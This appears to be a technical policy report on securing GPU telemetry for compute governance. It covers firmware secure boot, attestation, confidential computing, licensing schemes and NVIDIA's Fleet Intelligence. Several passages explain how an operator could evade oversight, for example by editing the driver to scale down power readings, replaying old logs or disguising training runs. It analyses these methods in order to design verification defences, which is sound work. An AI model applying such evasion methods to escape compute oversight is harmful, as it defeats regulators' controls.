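A replayed record of a GPU working hard would not necessarily look suspicious either. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 non-training configurations with training by arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The intensity of 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range for training. An operator can therefore submit a record of a busy GPU doing permitted work rather than claim that an expensive chip sat idle.

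### What each method costs

Forging or replaying readings doesn't slow training, because software on the host's CPU prepares the false report. A day of readings from one GPU is a few megabytes, and the operator can record it while running inference for paying customers.

At the penalties Gargiulo and Kulp measured, a training run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326 days if it were disguised. They also write that a forger would have to accept "some performance penalty", but they don't measure it.

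Forging readings also requires an operator to write the software, keep the false records consistent across perhaps thousands of GPUs, and rely on the staff who know about it to stay quiet. Being caught forging may also be worse than being caught disguising training. An operator accused of disguising training might argue that it was running an unusual kind of inference, but it would struggle to explain why it submitted Monday's readings as Tuesday's.

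These costs hardly grow with the length of the training run, whereas the cost of disguising the run does. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguise would be uneconomic at frontier scale, provided that hardware protects the telemetry. Without that protection, an owner who reports on itself can forge the readings instead. Better classifiers would make forging more attractive, because a disguised run would have to give up more speed to evade them. A cloud tenant with no access to the host or the driver can't forge the readings, so the cost of disguise still deters it.

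### Evidence of forgery in the field

The most direct evidence of forgery would be readings from a trustworthy meter on the same GPU that differed from the submitted readings for the same period by more than the known errors of both could explain. That alone wouldn't prove intent, since an accidental fault in the collecting agent could cause the same discrepancy.

A long series of readings that exactly matched an earlier one would be harder to explain, though a faulty telemetry agent might conceivably send a stored file twice. Investigators could establish intent by finding software on the operator's machines that altered readings, along with records showing that the operator had used it on real submissions. Staff testimony could support such a finding. A GPU simulator alone would prove little, since many clusters have a legitimate use for one. A laboratory demonstration would show that forgery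 was possible on a given system, but not that any operator had forged readings.

There appears to be no published case that meets this standard. Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, discuss forgery without citing an instance of it. In a later grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, Rahman writes that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software libraries and in the host's operating system "could allow an evader to spoof the telemetry". He seeks funding for a test machine with external sensors but does not describe an incident.

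The lack of published cases is weak evidence of how operators would behave under an agreement that relied on these readings. Regulators do not appear to use NVML readings to police training yet, so operators have had little reason to forge them for that purpose. A replay like the one above would also leave no sign in the submitted record, so nobody could report it without an independent measurement or a leak from inside the company.

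## Firmware signing and secure boot

Secure boot makes the GPU's firmware harder for an operator to tamper with than the host software. At start-up, each stage checks the next stage's signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. This protects only the firmware's part of the read path, but several proposals would rely on the firmware to help enforce limits on AI chips.

### How a GPU starts

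Code that checks signatures is useless if the operator can replace it, so booting has to start with code that nobody can change. On a GPU, this code sits in a boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes this arrangement as the industry norm. To check the vendor's signature, the chip also stores either the vendor's public key or a hash of that key. If it stores only the hash, the key can come with the firmware, and the chip accepts the key only if its hash matches the stored one.

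The checking code then tests each piece of firmware before running it:

h = SHA-384(firmware)

run the firmware only if Verify(public key, h, signature) = valid

An operator who edited the firmware would need NVIDIA's private key to sign the new version.

On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the root of trust is a small dedicated processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP starts from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power and completes its secure boot before the host's driver loads. The driver then sends it a message containing the next firmware's memory address, a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that firmware, which authenticates and launches the main program of the GSP, the control processor that communicates with the driver.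 On the earlier Ampere generation, the driver had to manage several more stages.

Since the public key comes from the driver, the FSP must also check that the key belongs to NVIDIA. Otherwise an owner could sign its own firmware and supply the matching key. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this check. In NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) mention a key fused onto the GPU and write that the root of trust verifies both the chip's identity and its firmware. They add that hardware prevents anyone from changing the firmware between loading and the next reset.

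Some boards also carry an external security chip. According to Gu and colleagues, both this chip and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware on these boards. The table shows the resulting chain.

| Code | What checks it | Does the host's driver supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| FSP boot ROM | Nothing, because the silicon fixes it | No |
| FSP firmware | Boot ROM, and the external chip if present | No |
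| First GSP firmware | FSP | Yes |
| Main GSP program | First GSP firmware | Yes |
| Firmware of SEC2, a processor that handles encryption | GSP | Not publicly known |
| Kernel driver | Nothing in this chain | It is the driver |

### Protection against old versions

A firmware signature remains valid after the vendor finds a flaw in the code, so an operator could reload an old, flawed version unless the chip blocks it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the usual defence, in which the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up and rejects any firmware below it.

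Suppose version 5 of a GPU's firmware has a flaw that lets the host change power readings inside the GPU, and version 6 fixes it. Once an owner installs version 6 and raises the stored minimum to 6, rollback protection stops the chip from running version 5. But rollback protection doesn't force anyone to update, so an owner who never installs version 6 can keep using version 5, whose signature is still valid. A verifier would need attestation to learn which version a remote GPU is running and whether its minimum has been raised.

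NVIDIA documents this protection for its current chips, but in little detail. Its product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation among the functions of the external security chip. (Revoking a key means the chip stops accepting signatures made with it.) NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that users of its Secure AI modes cannot downgrade from Hopper system firmware 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

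Two boards with the same GPU may have different firmware protections. During a shortage of the external chips, NVIDIA began selling versions of the A100 80GB PCIe and five other Ampere products without them. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these boards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. A verifier who knew only that an operator used A100s would not know whether the boards could revoke a stolen signing key.

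### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on GPU firmware proves that someone with the vendor's private key signed exactly those bytes. If NVIDIA has kept its key safe and signs only code it has approved, then NVIDIA approved the firmware.

The signature doesn't show that the firmware is correct or that its readings are accurate. Gu and colleagues note that secure boot cannot guarantee that firmware is free of vulnerabilities, or that the vendor hasn't since revoked it. NVIDIA could also sign code that, by mistake or on purpose, rounds power readings down or leaves part of the board out of them, and the check would still succeed. Even correct firmware could compute a wrong figure from a sensor that someone has tampered with.

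The firmware signature can't authenticate a particular reading. NVIDIA signs a firmware version once, before release, and every GPU of that type carries the same signature. The signature therefore can't show which chip produced a power reading taken months later, when it did so, or whether the number that reached the verifier is the one the firmware sent.

### Signed firmware under the owner's driver

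An owner can run NVIDIA's firmware unchanged and still forge every reading by editing the kernel driver. If the firmware correctly returns 600,000 milliwatts and the driver divides power values by four, NVML receives 150,000. The FSP will still find a valid signature at every restart, because it checks the code that the driver sends to the GPU, not what the driver does with the readings the GPU returns.

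Gu and colleagues ran their modified driver on top of NVIDIA's signed firmware, and the GPU worked normally. They used 1,588 command codes from NVIDIA's development kit to interpret the traffic between the driver and the GSP. They did not alter any power readings, but a driver that can read the GSP's replies can also change them.

The host has its own secure boot, which could in principle reject an edited driver. As Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, the motherboard stores certificates, and the operating system loads only drivers whose signatures match one of them. This works well against an intruder, but an owner who administers the machine can usually add their own certificate or turn the check off. If a cloud provider runs the host, the check can stop a tenant from replacing the driver.

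Secure boot stops an owner from running firmware that reports 150 watts whatever the sensor measures. Even a trustworthy driver would pass on that false value. If NVIDIA later added firmware that signed each reading inside the GPU, secure boot would also be needed to stop an owner from replacing it with a version that signed false readings.

### The mining limiter of 2021–2022

NVIDIA has already tried using its own code to recognise and restrict a workload that the hardware's owners wanted to run. In February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter meant to halve the card's mining speed. NVIDIA wanted to keep cards available for gamers and was preparing a separate product for miners.

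NVIDIA's limiter on Ethereum mining used a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware, according to Bryan Del Rizzo, an NVIDIA spokesman quoted in The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021). Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining specialist, thought that defeating it would take an insider with access to NVIDIA's signing process. Reports on 10 March 2021 that miners had succeeded were wrong. They were based on a screenshot of a card mining a different currency, Conflux, which the limiter did not cover. On Ethereum, the same kind of card still ran at about 25 million hashes a second, compared with about 45 million without the limit.

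Within days, NVIDIA mistakenly released a driver that removed the mining limit on some cards. The company extended the limiter to more models that spring, but miners gradually recovered the lost speed. By May 2022, four months before Ethereum stopped using mining, widely available software restored full speed on most of the affected cards. No forged NVIDIA firmware signature is publicly known to have been involved, so the limiter failed even though secure boot apparently worked.

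This is one case, and some of its differences from governance telemetry made the limiter easier to defeat, while others made it harder. A miner could see at once whether an attempt had worked, because mining software displays its speed, and one successful method could spread to everyone with the same card. An operator trying to fool a classifier would get no such feedback if the results went only to a regulator. But the limiter only had to recognise one known algorithm, whereas code that recognised AI training would have to cope with many model types and with operators who could afford to hire specialists. The limiter also acted inside the machine, so a miner had to defeat it to gain anything, whereas an owner who reports its own NVML readings can edit the report without touching the GPU.

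In its first weeks, experts called the limiter nearly impossible to break, but it lasted about 15 months. Data center GPUs often stay in use for several years, so early failures to defeat a firmware classifier would be weak evidence that it would hold up over a chip's working life.

### Risks at the signer

Secure boot requires everyone else to trust NVIDIA. If NVIDIA signs flawed firmware, every GPU whose stored minimum version permits that firmware will accept it. Petrie therefore recommends testing each release thoroughly and raising the minimum version as soon as a fix is available. The mistaken driver release of March 2021 shows that a vendor can undo its own restriction without any attack, although that release involved host software rather than GPU firmware.

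Someone could also steal the signing key. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal data from NVIDIA and demanded, among other things, that the company remove the mining limiter. The data it published included certificates for signing Windows drivers, which other attackers used to make malicious programs look like NVIDIA's. Nobody has reported that the group obtained GPU firmware keys.

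An attacker with a stolen driver certificate can get Windows to accept a modified driver, but the GPU will still reject modified firmware. The certificate adds little for an owner who can already load any driver. With a stolen firmware key, however, an owner could install firmware that falsifies power readings inside the GPU, and that firmware would pass secure boot. Petrie points out that an attacker could achieve the same result without stealing a key, by persuading an employee of the chip manufacturer to introduce a back door or sign modified firmware.

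Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because the firmware's source code is closed. Gu and colleagues had to speculate about parts of the GPU's start-up process, including how the GSP verifies SEC2. NVIDIA lists encrypted firmware among the protections it added in the Turing and Ampere generations. Encryption makes it harder for attackers to look for flaws, but it also keeps a regulator's experts from reading the code unless NVIDIA gives them access. Those experts can compare a GPU's readings with those of an external meter, but a test on one machine cannot rule out code that behaves differently under other conditions.

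### Putting governance functions in firmware

Some researchers want to use this protected code for more than starting the GPU. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed "on-chip governance mechanisms", backed by secure hardware, that would let a government deliver changes in export rules as software updates. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes metering and licensing among the mechanisms that could become conditions of export.

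Petrie worked out a licensing scheme in detail, building on earlier proposals. The GPU would refuse to compute without a license, a small file signed by a regulator that contains a chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. The firmware would handle each license as follows:

1. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the license names this chip, and confirms that the license number is higher than any already used.
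2. It records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. It reduces the meter as the clock runs, and stops the chip when the meter reaches zero.

The regulator's public key would be stored in the firmware, so NVIDIA's firmware signature would protect the key from replacement. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a GPU running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about 7.7 days.

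An owner who withholds telemetry can keep training, whereas one who withholds a license from its own GPU loses the use of the chip. The firmware also acts on its own count of cycles, so no reading has to pass through the host. But the meter counts training a model and running one in the same way, so it can't supply the evidence a verifier would want from NVML. Petrie expects the scheme to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to tell workloads apart.

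Replay is also a problem here, because the firmware would accept a used license again if an owner could restore the chip's memory to an earlier state. Petrie suggests recording licenses in one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one license per bit, 100 bits would allow 100 licenses, which at the size in his example would last about 770 days in total, so a regulator would have to issue larger ones. Alternatively, the chip could send a fresh nonce with each request and accept only a license that contained it.

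Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic version of the update would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one about six, with deployment possible within a year. For GPUs already in use, the main difficulty is getting owners to install the update, since they can keep running the older signed firmware. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law or making it a condition of future purchases or the warranty.

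### Replies to these proposals

Supporters of firmware controls accept that a determined attacker might defeat them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that checks a chip's location and license, with the aim of reducing the number of working smuggled chips rather than achieving perfect security. That standard may suit export control, where each disabled chip helps, but it works less well for limiting large training runs, because one well-funded operator who defeats the firmware across a whole cluster could carry out the prohibited run.

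*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that firmware designs could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure, and proposes building thousands of small circuits into each chip. Each circuit would independently check for a valid license and block an essential operation, such as routing data, if it had not received one. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand of them, at about 40,000 transistors each, would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip the size of the H100.

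That redundancy doesn't protect the key that signs the licenses. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licenses that every circuit would accept. Petrie therefore suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. The design would also have to go into chips before manufacture, so it couldn't be used on GPUs already in data centers.

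NVIDIA opposes all built-in controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He published the post in August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises a similar concern about trust in US technology in its discussion of the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 Senate bill that would require security mechanisms in exported AI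 chips.

Reber's argument is strongest against a mechanism that can disable GPUs remotely, because a stolen key or a bug could then shut down hospitals and enable extortion. It applies less to firmware that only measures and reports. NVIDIA's chips already run only firmware signed with one company's key, so a central point of failure exists whether or not anyone adds governance functions.

Reber instead favours optional monitoring software that users control. That suits a customer who wants to diagnose faults, but an owner reporting on itself to a regulator could use that control to change or withhold the readings.

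## Attestation and confidential computing on GPUs

Secure boot happens inside the machine, so a remote verifier can't see whether it succeeded or which firmware version it started. Attestation can show both, because the GPU signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings, and the verifier checks the signature. NVIDIA introduced its current attestation system with the Hopper generation as part of confidential computing, a set of features for cloud customers who don't want to trust the company that runs their servers. NVIDIA didn't design the system for regulatory use.

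### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA has published only parts of the procedure. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together much of the rest in 2025 from patents, conference talks and experiments on the open-source driver. In their account, the verifier is a program in a customer's virtual machine that checks the GPU before sending it any data. A regulator could run the same checks from outside:

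1. The verifier sends a nonce, here a random 32-byte number, to a program on the operator's machine. The program passes it to the GPU through NVML and the driver.
2. The GPU assembles a report containing the nonce and 64 measurements. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and not a sensor reading. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions.
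3. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key, and the program returns the report and the GPU's certificates.
4. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. It checks the report's signature and the nonce.
6. It downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests for those versions. These are signed files that list the hashes approved firmware should produce.
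7. It compares the measurements with the reference values.

The verdict is positive only if all of these hold:

Verify(attestation public key, report, signature) = valid

nonce in the report = nonce sent

*m<sub>i</sub>* ∈ *R<sub>i</sub>* for every measurement *i*

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is a measurement in the report and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the set of values NVIDIA allows for it.

The certificates show that the attestation key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Each one contains a public key, and the matching private key signs the item in the second column.

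| Certificate | What its private key signs | Where the verifier gets the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Model certificate | Its own stored copy |
| Model | Provisioner certificate | Driver |
| Provisioner | Device identity certificate | Driver |
| Device identity | Attestation certificate | GPU |
| Attestation | The report | GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy because a tampered driver could supply a false root and a matching chain of false certificates. The device identity key is stored in fuses that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never have access to this signing key.

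Every message in this exchange passes through the operator's software. The operator can withhold the report but can't change it without invalidating the signature, whereas it can freely change an unsigned power reading sent by the same route.

An operator could also forward the nonce to a different genuine GPU, whose reply would pass every check. The report identifies the chip that answered, so a verifier with a list of the expected chips would notice one that wasn't on it. But a valid reply shows only that the named chip was running and reachable after the verifier chose the nonce, not which job it was working on.

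### What the verdict covers

A verifier can use an outside service to check a GPU's evidence. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service does this and returns a signed verdict. NVIDIA also runs the services that supply reference values and revocation status. Intel offers a service that attests the processor and the GPU together, and it publishes a sample verdict for a machine with Blackwell GPUs (Intel, 2026). The sample's main entries for each GPU are as follows.

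| Entry | Value in Intel's sample |
|---|---|
| Chip model | GB100 |
| Unique identifier | A 48-digit number |
| Nonce in the report | Matches |
| Signature on the report | Valid |
| Certificates | Valid, none revoked |
| Secure boot | On |
| Debugging | Disabled |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 |
| Version of the start-up firmware (VBIOS) | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| Comparison with reference values | Success |

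There is no entry for power, temperature, utilization, memory use or any other workload counter. The underlying report consists of hashes and version information, and Gu and colleagues don't describe such an entry there either.

Comparing measurements with reference values would not work for workload counters. It works for firmware because every correct copy of a version has the same hash, which NVIDIA can publish in advance. A power reading changes from second to second, so NVIDIA has no correct value to publish. An idle GPU and one in the middle of a training run can therefore pass attestation with identical measurements. Signing the counters would require a different kind of record.

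The driver version entry in the verdict probably confirms that the firmware supplied with version 590.48.01 is genuine, not that the kernel driver is unmodified. A GPU can hash the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but it can't inspect the kernel driver, which runs on the host's processor. Gu and colleagues' modified driver ran even with the GPU in confidential computing mode. This is a good reason to follow Intel's advice and attest the processor as well, since its evidence can cover software that runs on the host.

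The verdict also describes the GPU only at the time of the check. NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event", which suits a customer who wants to check a GPU before sending it secrets. One check can stay informative until the GPU's next reset, when the operator could start an older version or change the security settings. A verifier could guard against this by sending new nonces at unpredictable times. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so checking every GPU once at a site with 10,000 of them would take 1,250 requests.

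Intel's service checks the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, so it doesn't verify the GPU independently. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no verdict. Intel also supports a local checker, which still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

### Confidential computing mode

Normally a cloud customer has to trust the provider, because the provider's hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Recent processors can prevent this with a trusted execution environment, an area that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the hypervisor can't obtain.

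Confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU. The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and agrees on a shared secret with the GPU's firmware at start-up. The driver and firmware derive keys from this secret to encrypt the data and commands sent between the processor and GPU. The GPU holds the customer's data in a protected region, which can take up around 90% of its memory, and blocks the host from reading it directly.

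Confidential computing mode doesn't slow recent hardware much. NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 test settings on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs running a large language model, but it tested only inference. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. A training run on 1,000 GPUs would therefore need at least 125 confidential virtual machines. The links between GPUs in the same virtual machine are unencrypted on Hopper and encrypted on Blackwell.

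Gu and colleagues tested how much a hostile host could see with confidential computing mode on. An H100 exposes about 4.2 million register fields (small storage locations that control the chip or report its status) to the host, and they read every one. With the mode off, 7.94% returned a value. With it on, only 1,042 fields did, about 0.02%, and almost all the others returned zero. NVIDIA doesn't document these registers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 1,042 relates to power or load. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain their purpose.

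Gu and colleagues found other small leaks. The messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but their headers weren't, and one header field sometimes revealed the type of command with high accuracy. Memory transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host could learn something about a transfer's size by timing it. A cloud provider might in theory use such leaks to monitor a tenant, but they would make a poor basis for a governance scheme because Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA as flaws and suggested fixes.

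All of this protects the tenant from the host, and the threat model includes attacks by the cloud provider's own administrators. A verifier needs protection from the tenant, and often from the infrastructure owner too. The tenant controls the workload in all three of the confidential computing deployments that NVIDIA describes. In one of them, for AI laboratories on dedicated hosts, the tenant also gets the whole host. The trusted boundary then includes the tenant's host software and administrators but excludes the infrastructure owner.

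Confidential computing can leave a regulator with less evidence. If a cloud customer switches to a confidential virtual machine, the driver and NVML move inside it, and a provider that used to read NVML directly loses those readings and keeps only its billing records.

Customers can't enable confidential computing alone on NVIDIA GPUs, because the host must set the mode and then reset the GPU. A regulator could therefore ask providers to refuse it to very large customers, though these customers have some of the strongest reasons to want it because their model weights are valuable. This issue hardly arises when owners report on their own GPUs, since the owner is both host and tenant and the mode would only protect one part of its system from another.

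### Performance counters and NVML readings

The GPU's hardware performance counters record events on the chip while code runs. Programmers read them with profiling tools to find out why a program is slow. NVIDIA disables them in confidential computing mode because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, someone could infer from them what the GPU is doing. Security researchers call such an unintended source of information a side channel. A classifier that detects training makes the same kind of inference, so a measure that protects the tenant's privacy can also take information away from a verifier.

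Developers can get the counters back in a mode called CC-DevTools. NVIDIA's descriptions of this mode differ. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all encryption stays on, whereas NVIDIA's introduction to the feature on the H100 describes a partial mode "with security protections disabled". Either way, a verifier shouldn't treat a GPU in this mode as fully protected.

Switching a GPU to CC-DevTools mode should be visible in an attestation. According to Gu and colleagues, the attestation report includes the GPU's current security settings, and Intel's sample verdict has a debugging entry set to "disabled". Intel doesn't say explicitly that CC-DevTools changes this entry, but that is the most natural reading. If so, an operator who turned the counters back on to collect data for a verifier would have to explain why the GPU was in debugging mode.

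Governance classifiers have mostly used readings other than these hardware counters. Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals, such as power and temperature, all come from ordinary NVML queries, and disabling the profiling counters doesn't by itself remove any of them. Disabling the counters may affect NVML's GPM metrics, because those rely on continuously running counters on the chip, but it isn't clear from NVIDIA's descriptions of the mode whether it does.

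NVIDIA's white paper and its introduction to confidential computing mode also don't list which NVML readings remain available. They do show that NVML still works inside the confidential virtual machine, because the tenant's software uses it there to fetch the attestation report. Power and temperature probably remain readable there, but someone would have to test this on each GPU model and driver version.

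Confidential computing mode also greatly restricts other access to the GPU. Technicians can normally read a GPU's temperature and performance counters through the server's management controller, the BMC. In confidential computing mode, the GPU provides only an "anonymous card health-only level of detail", according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, who don't specify whether that includes power. The table compares the two modes for a rented GPU.

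| Who reads | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, through host software | NVML, if the provider runs the driver, and many GPU registers | 1,042 undocumented register fields on the H100, and encrypted traffic |
| Provider, through the BMC | Inventory, temperature, performance counters | Anonymous health information |
| Tenant, through NVML | All readings, if the tenant runs the driver | Attestation report, and probably power and temperature |
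| Tenant, through profiling tools | Hardware performance counters | Nothing, except in CC-DevTools mode |

So the party best placed to read the GPU's telemetry is the tenant. The encryption between the GPU and the driver doesn't help a verifier who distrusts that tenant, because it relies on shared keys. To protect a reading on its way to the driver, the GPU computes an authentication tag:

tag = MAC(*k*, reading)

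A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, the tag, nobody can feasibly compute without the key *k*. The driver recomputes the tag with its own copy of *k*, so it can detect any change the host has made. But anyone who controls the driver, such as the tenant, can also compute a valid tag for a reading the GPU never sent. If the GPU reports 600 watts, the tenant can produce a valid tag for 150 watts, and a third party couldn't tell which reading came from the GPU.

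A digital signature would avoid this problem, but NVIDIA's GPUs use one for the attestation report and not for power readings.

### Running the monitoring agent in an enclave

One apparent solution is to run the collecting agent inside a trusted execution environment on the processor, which can then attest the agent much as the GPU attests its firmware. The agent creates a key pair inside that environment and includes a hash of the public key in the processor's signed report. A verifier who recognises the agent's code in the report can conclude that records signed with the matching private key came from that code.

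This would stop some of the simplest forgeries. The operator couldn't replace the agent with a version that divides every power reading by four, use the agent's key to sign invented values, or edit the records afterwards without detection. If each record also included a sequence number and a recent nonce from the verifier, the operator couldn't submit an old log as a new one.

Attesting the monitoring agent does not protect the data it receives. Suppose the agent runs in an enclave, but the GPU and its driver stay on an ordinary host that the owner controls. The agent has to request power readings from that driver. If the GPU draws 600 watts and the owner has modified the driver to report 150, the agent signs 150. The verifier then has strong evidence that the monitoring software is unmodified, but the attestation does not reveal that the reading is false.

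The driver therefore has to run inside the enclave too, with the GPU in confidential computing mode. The host can no longer alter the readings, because they arrive over the encrypted link. But in this mode only the driver in the virtual machine that has the GPU can use it, so the monitoring agent has to share that virtual machine with the training job. If the tenant administers the machine, the tenant can load a modified driver after start-up, and an attestation of what the machine contained at launch wouldn't reveal the change.

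The verifier could instead require an approved system image that contains an approved driver and agent and doesn't allow administrator logins. The tenant's job would run inside it as a container, a package of software with limited rights, so it couldn't replace the driver. The processor's report would show that the machine had started the approved image, and the GPU's report would show that the connected GPU was running genuine firmware.

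| Arrangement | What it secures | Where someone can still falsify the input |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in an enclave, driver on the host | The agent, its key and its records | Driver and NVML, by whoever runs the host |
| Agent and driver in a confidential virtual machine that the tenant administers | The above, and the link to the GPU | Driver, NVML and agent, by the tenant |
| Agent and driver in an image approved by the verifier, tenant's job in a container | The above, and the driver | GPU firmware and sensors, or the driver if the job breaks out of its container |

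Of these arrangements, only the approved image protects the readings from both the tenant and the host's owner. NVIDIA's container deployment is the closest existing product because it relies on an enforced policy for the workload, but NVIDIA designed it for a tenant who controls that workload and wants protection from the host.

Getting operators to accept such an image may be the hardest part. Frontier laboratories rent bare-metal servers partly because they want control of the software that an approved image would lock down. They would then need the verifier's consent to update a driver or fix an operating system fault. Large training jobs also use fast network equipment and custom GPU routines, and each exception for these would give the job another possible way to reach the driver.

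The operator could stop running even a perfect image. NVIDIA excludes denial of service from its threat model because whoever runs the host can always disconnect a virtual machine or cut its power. The verifier would still need rules for handling gaps in the telemetry and an independent record of the operator's GPUs. Someone who extracted the processor's attestation key by attacking the hardware could also imitate an enclave that didn't exist.

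### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for data centers that collects many of the readings a verifier would want. Customers install an agent on their own machines, and it sends GPU telemetry to a portal that NVIDIA hosts. NVIDIA described the data as read-only and "customer managed and customizable", and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches.

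The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a tool for finding overheating, faulty parts and idle GPUs across large sites. The agent's README (NVIDIA, 2026) lists power, temperature, clock speeds, utilization and memory among the metrics the agent collects. These overlap with most of the nine signals in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, so the portal might hold enough information to run a similar classifier, if the readings are genuine and frequent enough.

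The agent collects this telemetry on the host, and the GPU doesn't sign it. The agent uses DCGM to get data, and that monitoring tool has a test function that can insert values no GPU produced. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how the agent finds the available components, collects their telemetry, evaluates their health and publishes the results. Sending those results to a remote service is optional. The customer installs the agent with full administrator rights, and its open-source license lets anyone modify the code. Access to the code helps customers check what the agent sends to NVIDIA, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest customer to build a version that sends different data.

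Fleet Intelligence uses signatures in a separate check of the hardware and firmware. NVIDIA says this check relies on its Remote Attestation Service and reference manifests. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the agent supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, it can still send telemetry, but without attestation. The check works outside confidential computing mode, so a customer can prove a GPU's identity without enabling that mode.

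Showing attestation results alongside telemetry could be misleading. A dashboard might show a Blackwell GPU as attested and drawing 150 watts. The attestation would be good evidence that the chip was genuine and ran approved firmware, but it would not make the power figure more credible, since that figure would still come only from the customer's software.

When the service was new, operators could also decline to use it. For that reason, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work as a control on smuggling. That has partly changed. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the aim is to combat chip smuggling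 and diversion.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. NVIDIA will use it to verify chips' identity and location during inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply. The requirement makes it harder for companies to withhold telemetry altogether, but they can forge the readings as easily as before.

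Location may be easier to verify than workload. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking system uses server telemetry and communication delays. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, its sender can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A dishonest host can add delay to make a GPU seem farther away, but it can't make the GPU seem closer than it is. This limit applies to the GPU only if the timed reply must come from the GPU itself. If host software can answer, the operator could leave a small server in the approved country and move the GPUs elsewhere.

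NVIDIA also plans to inspect sites in person after delivery, which suggests that it doesn't intend to rely on the software alone. An inspector can check whether a GPU is in the right building, but learns little about what it computed the week before. The only information Fleet Intelligence has about that computation is the telemetry that the customer's own machine sends.

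## What a signed measurement record would have to contain

Telemetry would be much stronger evidence if the GPU signed each reading before passing it to the customer's machine. The first step would be to decide what each signed record should contain.

Rahman and Tajdari offer a starting point. They list three protections that their classifier would need before a regulator could rely on it against a dishonest owner:

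- Tamper-resistant read path: the monitoring agent gets the counters from a source that the operator can't alter. This could be an attested enclave at the edge of the GPU's firmware, or a chain of firmware that secure boot has checked.
- Authenticated channel: a key rooted in the hardware signs the telemetry, and nonces and rate limits guard against replay.
- Secure boot of the monitoring software: the verifier receives an attestation of the agent, the classifier's weights and the code that computes its inputs, so the operator can't swap in a more lenient classifier.

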